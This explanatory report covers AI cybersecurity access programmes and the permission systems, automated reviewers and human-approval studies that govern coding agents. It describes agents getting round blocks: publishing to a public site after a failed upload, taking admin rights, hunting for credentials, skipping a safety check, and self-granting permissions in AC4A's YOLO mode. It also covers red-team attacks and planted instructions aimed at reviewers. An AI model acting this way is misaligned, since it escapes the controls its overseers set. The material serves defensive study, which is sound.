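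OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using requests involving an exploit for a published flaw. The default model refused to write the exploit. With trusted access, the same model wrote it and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a workflow for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy. The prompt gave only the site's address, with no proof that the user had permission to attack it, so at this highest level OpenAI relied heavily on having vetted the customer beforehand.

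When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It doesn't publish how much each factor counts. The last one presumably favours a company whose software protects thousands of customers over one that only wants to protect itself.

Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee access. This rule is sensible because attackers can pay too, and salespeople have a reason to want large customers approved.

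OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or use it in products or services for other people. Customers may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. However, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* excludes "externally offered security services", which seems to rule out a testing firm's ordinary work for clients. OpenAI directs companies to a separate partner programme if they want to serve customers. A testing firm would be wise to ask OpenAI which rule applies before using Daybreak on a client's system.

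In June, a customer had to reserve a whole organisation account or workspace for internal security work. Customers with the newer controls can now limit Daybreak to a single internal project. Even after approval, Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects. People who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, through a ChatGPT account must also turn Daybreak on before sending a request. This is closer to least privilege than Anthropic's Team plan, which gives Defense access to every user automatically.

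Some safeguards still apply to Red customers. In May, OpenAI said it would continue to block credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately.

### What each programme verifies

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also verifies individuals' identity, and requires them to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where it offers the programme. These checks make it harder for someone who has lost access to return under a new name, but they reveal very little about what the person intends to do.

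Anthropic asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, along with the evidence for the upper tiers. OpenAI has an outside company, Persona, verify the business, then checks for itself whether the business is eligible and suitable. Helton compares such programmes to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify their customers, learn what normal activity looks like for each one and examine the riskier ones more closely.

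Anthropic also considers who might end up with the capabilities. An earlier October version of *Cyber Verification Program* said Anthropic might refuse an organisation if someone could divert the capabilities or legally compel the organisation to provide access. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest firm could therefore be refused because of where it operates or whom it works for.

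A user's purpose is the hardest thing to verify. Both developers ask applicants to describe their work, and Anthropic's Red Team tier also asks for confirmation that each test is authorised. But neither developer's published requirements include the system owner's written consent for each test. Developers therefore have to judge purpose largely from what customers do after approval, which is the main argument for keeping customers' data. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access through other companies' platforms, where it has less information about who users are and what they want.

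Both developers check security controls because anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its relaxed safeguards. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key, which OpenAI can verify itself, and they can lose access if they remove the key. Organisations must use single sign-on for Red, so staff log in with their company accounts. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts software requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

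Anthropic asks organisations in its upper tiers to attest to a longer list of protections, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Its systems enforce some of the rules, such as the expiry of API keys. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic seems to rely mainly on the organisation's attestation.

Neither programme vets individual agents. Once a workspace has relaxed safeguards, they apply to any agent that runs there, including one that has read an instruction planted in the code it is examining. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks, both from misuse and from their own behaviour. It recommends running them in a sandbox without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and having an automated reviewer check any action that reaches outside the sandbox.

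### Complaints from users

Axios reported in August that many people who defend computer systems were getting high refusal rates from several developers' models. Some OpenAI customers had this problem even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which complied with only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced security work. OpenAI says the model's successor, which complied with 95.0%, addresses their complaints. OpenAI chose the test requests, so customers with different work may see less improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that its approved users may still be blocked on work their tier allows, and says it is trying to reduce these blocks.

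Before October, Anthropic also wrote that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and offered an appeal form. It now tells unsuccessful applicants to reapply after seven days instead. Reapplying helps someone who left out a document, but is less useful to someone whose evidence Anthropic misjudged.

Reviews have also become slower for some applicants. Before October, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. When it launched the new tiers, it raised the target to seven, and it has since returned to two for Defense. Red Team reviews are taking longer than their two-week target, which Anthropic attributes to high demand. Giving applicants a lower tier while they wait helps a company that mostly does defensive work, but not a testing firm that needs to build exploits.

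Applicants to OpenAI's programme have complained that they can't find out why they failed. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user reported that support staff couldn't determine what was wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't override the result or give more details, and that the programme didn't allow retries or appeals. It now lets some applicants try again, but support staff still can't explain the checks or change a decision. In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria". Its account-security rules for individuals are clear and objective, but OpenAI can still refuse an applicant who meets them all without saying why.

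Some users lost access after OpenAI had approved them. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing Blue access on August 19 and noted that several other verified users seemed to have lost theirs at about the same time. Another user, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, had held Blue access for more than a month before losing it. OpenAI confirmed a technical fault and told this user to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible.

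OpenAI has since apologised for a fault in its verification process that led it to remove access from some Blue accounts. It asked those users to apply again under the current requirements but did not guarantee to restore their access. A temporary extension for users with no sign of misuse would have been fairer, because people who had done nothing wrong had to stop work while they waited. OpenAI may still have had good reason to repeat a faulty check.

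Some people who use Claude through another company's software had no way to apply for approval. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a coding tool, a developer of security apps wrote that most of their prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 were blocked. The instructions on Anthropic's form were to apply through Cursor, but the developer couldn't find a way to. Cursor replied that it was working on one and would offer it first to customers on its Enterprise plan. In a later thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, Cursor confirmed that Enterprise teams could apply but users on individual plans couldn't.

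Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* now explains how an Enterprise administrator can create a group for the security team and apply to Anthropic on its behalf. Anthropic decides whether to approve the application. Cursor can't honour zero data retention for requests to the models with relaxed safeguards. The page lists only Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, whereas Anthropic's new tiers start with Opus 5.5. Anthropic's October terms let platforms offer both Defense and Red Team access, but customers need an enrolment link from their platform. An independent researcher on an individual Cursor plan may find it easier to apply to Anthropic directly and use Claude without Cursor.

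## What happens when a working agent meets a block?

Requests made through access packages and verification programmes can take days. A coding agent in the middle of a task may attempt hundreds of actions in a day, and it needs a decision on each risky one within seconds. Fixed rules determine most of these decisions, and a person or another AI model makes the rest.

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug on the checkout page and share the fix with colleagues. The agent reads the code, edits a file and runs the tests. It then tries to upload the change to the company's shared code repository with the command "git push".

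### The order of the checks

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common order for permission checks. The software checks an action against the deny rules, then the allow rules, and refers it to a person if neither applies. They suggest basing the rules on whether an action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

The shop might deny any command that deletes the customer database and allow the command that runs the tests. When the agent runs the tests, the command matches an allow rule and no deny rule, so the tests start at once. The upload matches neither kind of rule, so the developer gets a prompt.

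Checking deny rules first stops a broad permission from cancelling a specific prohibition, but it also prevents an allow rule from creating an exception. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a rule denying every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks a harmless command that lists stored files, even if an allow rule names that command. To make an exception, users have to narrow the deny rule.

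Products check their permission rules in different orders. Suppose the shop allows all "git" commands but wants a prompt before "git push". Claude Code checks the prompt rule before the allow rule, so the developer gets the prompt. Docker's agent software checks the allow rule first, so the push goes ahead without a prompt. A company that copies its rules from one product to another could lose its prompts without noticing.

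Anthropic's toolkit for building agents checks actions in a longer sequence. A company's own scripts run first and can refuse an action, but their approval doesn't override the deny and prompt rules that come next. The session's general mode then applies, followed by the allow rules. Finally, a function written by the agent's builder decides any action that the earlier steps haven't settled. Anthropic warns that this function never receives actions that an earlier step approved, so an important safety check placed there may rarely run.

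### What the approver sees and what the agent gets back

Claude Code's permission prompt for a test run shows the command and a short description, "Run the test suite". The developer can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for similar commands, switch to automated review, or refuse.

That is enough to judge a test run but not an upload, because "git push" doesn't show which changes will leave the computer or who will be able to read them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a fuller display for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The approver would see who made the request, the reason for it, the tool's exact inputs and a preview of what would change. The preview is probably the most useful part, since an agent can give a convincing reason for a bad action.

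When a developer refuses a permission request in Claude Code, they can add a comment, such as "upload it to the test branch instead". The agent receives the comment as the reason for the refusal and keeps working. Without a comment, the agent normally stops and waits.

Automated reviewers return a reason too. In Claude Code, it is usually just the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go. Codex gets the reviewer's explanation and, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, instructions not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

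Explaining why an action was blocked helps the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. But an agent can misunderstand or ignore these instructions and try again, so both products count refusals and step in when there are too many.

### How OpenAI runs Codex on its own systems

OpenAI's own staff use Codex in a sandbox that limits what it can do (OpenAI, 2026). By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the current project folder, but it has no network access and needs approval to change files elsewhere.

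Some command rules make exceptions to the sandbox. For example, OpenAI lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval and inspect a Kubernetes system without altering it. Other rules block dangerous commands or require approval for them.

Network lists work in a similar way. OpenAI's example settings allow its own websites and a Microsoft login page, and block Pastebin, a site where anyone can publish text. Codex needs approval to reach an unfamiliar site. If a site is on both lists, it is blocked.

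OpenAI's administrators also impose settings that staff can't override, including one that keeps Codex inside a sandbox. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that an administrator's command rules can forbid a command or require a prompt for it, but can't allow it. If an administrator's rule conflicts with a user's, the stricter one applies.

If an administrator distributes these settings through OpenAI's cloud service, Codex runs without them on any computer that has no valid saved copy and can't fetch a new one. A company can reduce this risk by also installing the settings on each computer, as OpenAI does.

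When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent can decide in place of the developer, which OpenAI calls Auto-review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that they separated the reviewer from the main agent because OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

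The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the session, including the user's messages and relevant tool results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them, and it denies critical ones. It can approve a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no deny rule matches. If the reviewer gives no usable answer, the action doesn't run.

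Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted staff 720 times instead of three. The sandbox provides most of the convenience by letting more than nine-tenths of the actions run without review. Auto-review therefore can't catch harm done inside the project folder, such as a security flaw the agent writes into the checkout code.

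Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A developer who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer considers that approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic's equivalent is auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Anthropic has since extended the default to interactive sessions on its other plans.

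The permission rules still apply first. Claude Code then approves edits inside the project folder and most reading. The classifier reviews most of what remains, mainly network requests and shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Auto mode sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier.

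According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something, and the results because planted instructions usually get in through them. A separate filter scans the results for such instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the main agent reads the results.

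If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell without the tool results whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. OpenAI's Codex reviewer does receive tool results, so it can check such a number, but instructions planted in those results can also reach it.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to lean towards blocking. It reasons about the case at length only if the first stage flags the action, so routine commands get a fast answer. The second stage clears most of the false alarms.

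By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories linked to it when the session began. Its rules block actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, or bypass other people's review. For example, they block mass deletion in cloud storage, turning off logs, running code straight from the internet and deploying changes to a live system. The shop's upload would normally go through, because auto mode allows uploads to the repository the agent is working in. If the agent had linked a new repository during the session, the classifier would block uploads to it unless the developer had named it.

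The user can lift many of these blocks, but only with a specific request. As Anthropic explains, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but a direct request to force-push a particular branch does. Such an approval normally covers one action. A few blocks, discussed in a later section, stay in place whatever the user writes.

The developer can add restrictions in the same way. If they write "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier blocks uploads until they lift the restriction. The restriction exists only in the conversation, so Claude Code may lose it when shortening a long session to save space. A developer who needs a firm guarantee should write a deny rule.

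If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the next prompt turns auto mode on again. Users can't change these limits.

The limits have less effect when an agent runs unattended. Claude Code originally ended such a run once it reached a limit. According to Anthropic, the current version prevents the blocked action but lets the agent keep working. Each new action must still pass the checks, but hitting the same block repeatedly no longer ends the run.

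### When an agent tries another route or asks for too much

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

The obstacle in that case was an ordinary technical fault, and no one had told the agent that the report was off limits. Publishing the report elsewhere would have put it online but also exposed it to outsiders. A list of blocked sites would have helped only if it included that site. OpenAI's rule that unfamiliar sites need approval is a better fit because nobody has to predict which sites an agent will try.

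In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. This mistake is easy to miss because the role would have worked. Auto mode caught it by comparing the role with the request, and anyone who approves permissions can do the same. If the shop's customer-service agent asks for administrator rights so that it can issue refunds, the approver should offer it the refund permission instead.

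In the remaining case, Claude tried during a long session to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs that Kubernetes runs together. It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors while they were training AI models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

In each case, Claude found a safer route or checked with the user. Anthropic chose these examples to support its product, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. But they resemble entries in the company's incident log. In one entry, an agent that failed to log in to a service began searching the computer for other credentials. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check.

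### Four responses to a denial

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a permission system that lets its operator choose how an agent responds to a denial. The system first works out what the agent lacks by subtracting the permission it has from the permission it needs. For example, if an agent has permission to read a user's calendar for January and tries to read it from January 1 to February 15, it lacks permission for the first 15 days of February. If the calendar application defines permissions only by month, the missing permission covers all of February, so coarse permissions lead to a larger request than the task requires.

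AC4A then offers four settings:

| Setting | What happens after a denial | Who approves new access |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission | The user |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to avoid the blocked resource, or asks how to proceed | Nobody, because access stays the same |
| Infer | An AI model drafts the missing permission and the agent presents it | The user |
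| YOLO | An AI model drafts the permission and adds it, and the agent tries again | Nobody |

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure, provided the user writes the permissions by hand. Infer saves the user some work by having a model draft the permission, but an instruction planted in a web page could influence the model. The user would then have to notice that the draft is too broad.

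In AC4A's YOLO ("you only live once") setting, a denial leads automatically to a grant. For example, an agent asked to find room for a meeting may try to delete an existing appointment. AC4A refuses because the agent can only read the calendar. The model then infers that deleting requires permission to change the calendar and adds that permission, so the next attempt succeeds. Sharma and Grossman write that this setting "is not secure at all beyond logging that the agent added permissions". They recommend it only for experiments or where a record of what happened is enough.

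YOLO is unsafe because it uses an AI model only to work out which permission would make an action succeed. Auto-review and auto mode also use AI models, but they use them to decide whether the action should happen and can block it.

### Approving the exact call

Podala Narasimha proposes that an approval should cover a single call, meaning one tool with one set of inputs. In his example, errors rise in a company's payment service and an agent proposes restarting the checkout program. A gateway, software that sits between the agent and its tools, holds the call until the engineer on duty approves it.

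The gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short code computed from the tool's name and its inputs. Changing even one character of the inputs produces a different hash. If the agent later tries to restart another program, the hash doesn't match and the gateway requests approval again. Without the hash, an approval for a $40 refund to one customer might also let through a $4,000 refund to another.

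The approval should also expire, because circumstances can change while the call stays the same. Restarting the checkout program may be sensible at 2 a.m. when it is failing, but at noon, after someone has fixed the fault, the same restart would only interrupt customers, even though its hash still matches. For the same reason, an approval should normally work only once, like the single retry in Codex.

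A hash also misses changes to anything the inputs refer to. If an engineer approves a call that runs a script named "deploy" and the agent then edits the script before the call runs, the name and the hash stay the same but the script does something else. The gateway would need to include the script's contents in the hash, or the agent would need to lose edit access to the script after approval.

### Judging the effect instead of the tool's name

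Permission rules often name a tool or the opening words of a command, but the same tool can do harmless and harmful things. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that changes how many copies of a program are running. A rule that allows this tool by name lets an agent go from three copies to five, which adds capacity, but also to zero, which switches the program off.

An agent can also produce the same effect in more than one way. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule for "git push" doesn't match "git -C . push", which uploads the same code. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the agent can open a file with its built-in tools or with a shell command, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

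Auto mode's classifier therefore has instructions to judge what an action would really do. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. If the agent joins several commands, the classifier treats them as one action. It also considers where an upload is going, since sending code to the team's private repository is routine but sending it to a public one could be a leak. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

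This covers far more cases than a list of names, but it depends on a model's judgment, which can be wrong (the next section covers how often). Allow rules can also bypass the classifier. A narrow rule for one command stays active in auto mode and may let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't think of. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay.

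Some harmful effects are simple enough to block with a fixed rule in the system that would carry them out. In Podala Narasimha's design, the Kubernetes server rejects any request from an agent to reduce a program to zero copies, even if the agent bypasses the gateway with a stolen credential. A fixed rule is more dependable than a model when it can describe the harmful effect, but a model is more useful when the answer depends on context, such as whether the user meant to publish a file.

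### Reviewing a series of permitted steps

Even a careful review of each action can miss harm caused by several actions together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Either step may be fine alone, but together they could leak data. At the shop, the coding agent might read customers' addresses while investigating the checkout bug and later email a bug report to an outside supplier. An approver who saw only the email might not realise that it could contain addresses.

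Ordinary access control can let the agent read the database and send email, or withhold either permission, but it usually takes no account of what the agent has already done, so it can't allow each action and forbid the combination. Kaptein and colleagues propose a check that takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next action and the current state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action would break a policy. The same email would get a low probability if the agent had read only public documents, and a high one if it had just read customer records.

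Asking a person to approve the email doesn't fully solve the problem. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the earlier steps may already have broken a rule, and that someone could steer an agent to the approval through a series of innocent-looking steps. The approver needs to know what the agent has read as well as the email itself.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, also argues for checks that use the session's history, and proposes responses other than allowing or denying an action. For example, the software could change the email's contents or reduce what the agent may do from then on. Tallam has tested the core of such a system, but not with a live agent, and Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. It therefore isn't yet clear how many harmful sequences these checks would catch or how much useful work they would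 block.

Current products do some of this. The reviewers in Codex and Claude Code both receive part of the session's history. When a helper agent finishes in Claude Code, the classifier also reviews the helper's actions before the main agent reads its report. But Claude Code leaves simple file reads out of the requests it sends to its classifier. If the shop's agent had opened a file of customer addresses, the classifier might have no record of that when it judged the email.

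A company can also look for a dangerous combination of abilities, which is simpler than predicting every harmful sequence. Podala Narasimha recommends requiring a person's approval before one session combines untrusted content, access to sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally. The shop's customer-service agent already reads strangers' emails, looks up customers' orders and sends replies. By this standard, a person should approve its replies, or the shop should split the work so that the agent that reads emails can't look up orders.

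## How well do reviewers catch dangerous requests?

Human review makes an agent safer only if the reviewer refuses dangerous actions. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested how often people refuse them.

### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

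The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

These counts also show that an inattentive person adds little as a second check on an automated reviewer. If the classifier and a tester had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed.

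People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many prompts. But fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have understood what they were reading, and others may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

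Anthropic had a product to promote, and its account includes no examples of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that somewhat different commands probably wouldn't reverse it.

### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many users click without reading. An earlier engineering report put the figure at 93%.

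But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal traffic, a higher rate than Claude Code's users did. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

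Claude Code users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably mean that the user wanted a different design, so the figure doesn't measure how often users catch danger. It does show that people who approve nearly every command will still read and refuse a plan. A plan describes the work as a whole, and users usually have an opinion about that.

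### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded, from 0 to 10, how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm that users had requested.

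Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of such actions at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

Unlike the paid testers, these people were working on their own projects, so this result makes it less likely that the experiment's finding came only from the artificial setting.

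But the percentages don't measure how often serious harm happens in ordinary use, since most sessions are never flagged. They could also differ because the safety systems flag more sessions in one mode than in the other. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts attract attention. The shares would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so this remains possible.

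Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes cause more damage. The experiment avoids this problem because each tester and the classifier judged the same command.

### Ten dangerous requests in 10,000

Suppose agents at a large company make 10,000 requests, and ten of them are dangerous. At the testers' average rate, people would catch one or two of the ten. The classifier would catch about nine.

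The classifier would also block some harmless requests. The August study gives no rate for this, but Anthropic's earlier engineering report does, for a version of the classifier that ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, that version blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, compared with 11% missed in the August study.

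| Reviewer and source of the rate | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average in the August study | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not reported |
| People after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | Not reported |
| Classifier, August study | 8.9 | 1.1 | Not reported |
| Classifier, earlier report on real actions | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The earlier classifier would block about 48 requests, only eight of them dangerous. Most blocks would be false alarms because harmless requests are so much more common, even though the classifier correctly allows 99.6% of them. This is tolerable in a coding session, where the agent usually finds another way, but it would be more of a problem if each block made an employee restart a two-week application.

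The same report shows that reducing false alarms lets more dangerous requests through. The classifier's quick first stage, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. In the example, that means about 850 false blocks and 0.7 missed dangerous actions. Adding the slower second stage removes about 810 of the false blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous request. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the request could do. If it might delete the customer database, it could be reasonable to accept the 810 extra interruptions to block it.

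Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated an earlier approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

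The engineering report concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is sound only if there are few enough of these changes for people to read each one.

### Attacks on automated reviewers

The missed actions in Anthropic's report were mostly an agent's own mistakes. An attacker can choose an action specifically to try to get past a reviewer, so Anthropic also had outside companies test auto mode.

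Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and the miss rate fell to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had seen, so it makes the classifier look slightly better than it is. Among attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, 7% isn't an estimate of what auto mode misses in normal use.

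Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, tested instructions planted in material that an agent reads:

| Agent | Success rate with automated review | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Claude Code had the better rates, but they are little evidence of how well auto mode works as a reviewer, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. Auto-review, by contrast, cut the success rate of attacks on Codex by about two-thirds. The test did not include the protections built into each company's own browser tools.

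OpenAI's own results are from April 2026, when Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended. It denied 99.3% of artificial cases in which planted instructions led an agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. When they included planted instructions to delete or tamper with data, the rate fell to 90.2%, mostly because Auto-review rated the missed cases as too minor to block. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published its comparison, so both companies' figures for it may be out of date.

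OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 89% don't show which product is better, because each company used its own test cases. Trębacz and colleagues warn that human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but someone who finds a request it wrongly approves may be able to reuse the trick.

### How developers describe their own approvals

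Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals get little attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

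Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code later doesn't make up for a careless approval.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful when approving requests either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more incidents and approved more requests. The survey can't show what caused the gap, but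 it suggests that a company shouldn't expect a training session about past incidents to fix its approvals.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more requests without close review, so reviewers may pay the least attention to the agents that do the most. But developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. They may be careful people in general, or it may help to have something concrete to look at.

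These are developers' reports of their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because people had finished too quickly. Approving without close review is also sometimes reasonable, such as when a developer has already seen an agent run the same test fifty times.

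Prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

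Users often have to choose between too many prompts and too little control. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They found that most relied at least partly on frequent prompts, while the automated reviewers gave users little insight into their decisions or control over them. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that a permission rule covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance.

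### Is human approval useless?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people can do much better than 13.6%, so that figure alone is not a reason for companies to stop asking them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

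One group approved or refused every action after reading a plain-language description that named the data, recipient or amount involved. These participants blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. They seem to have read the descriptions, since their approval rates varied widely by action. Only 21% approved a public post saying the user was travelling, while 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

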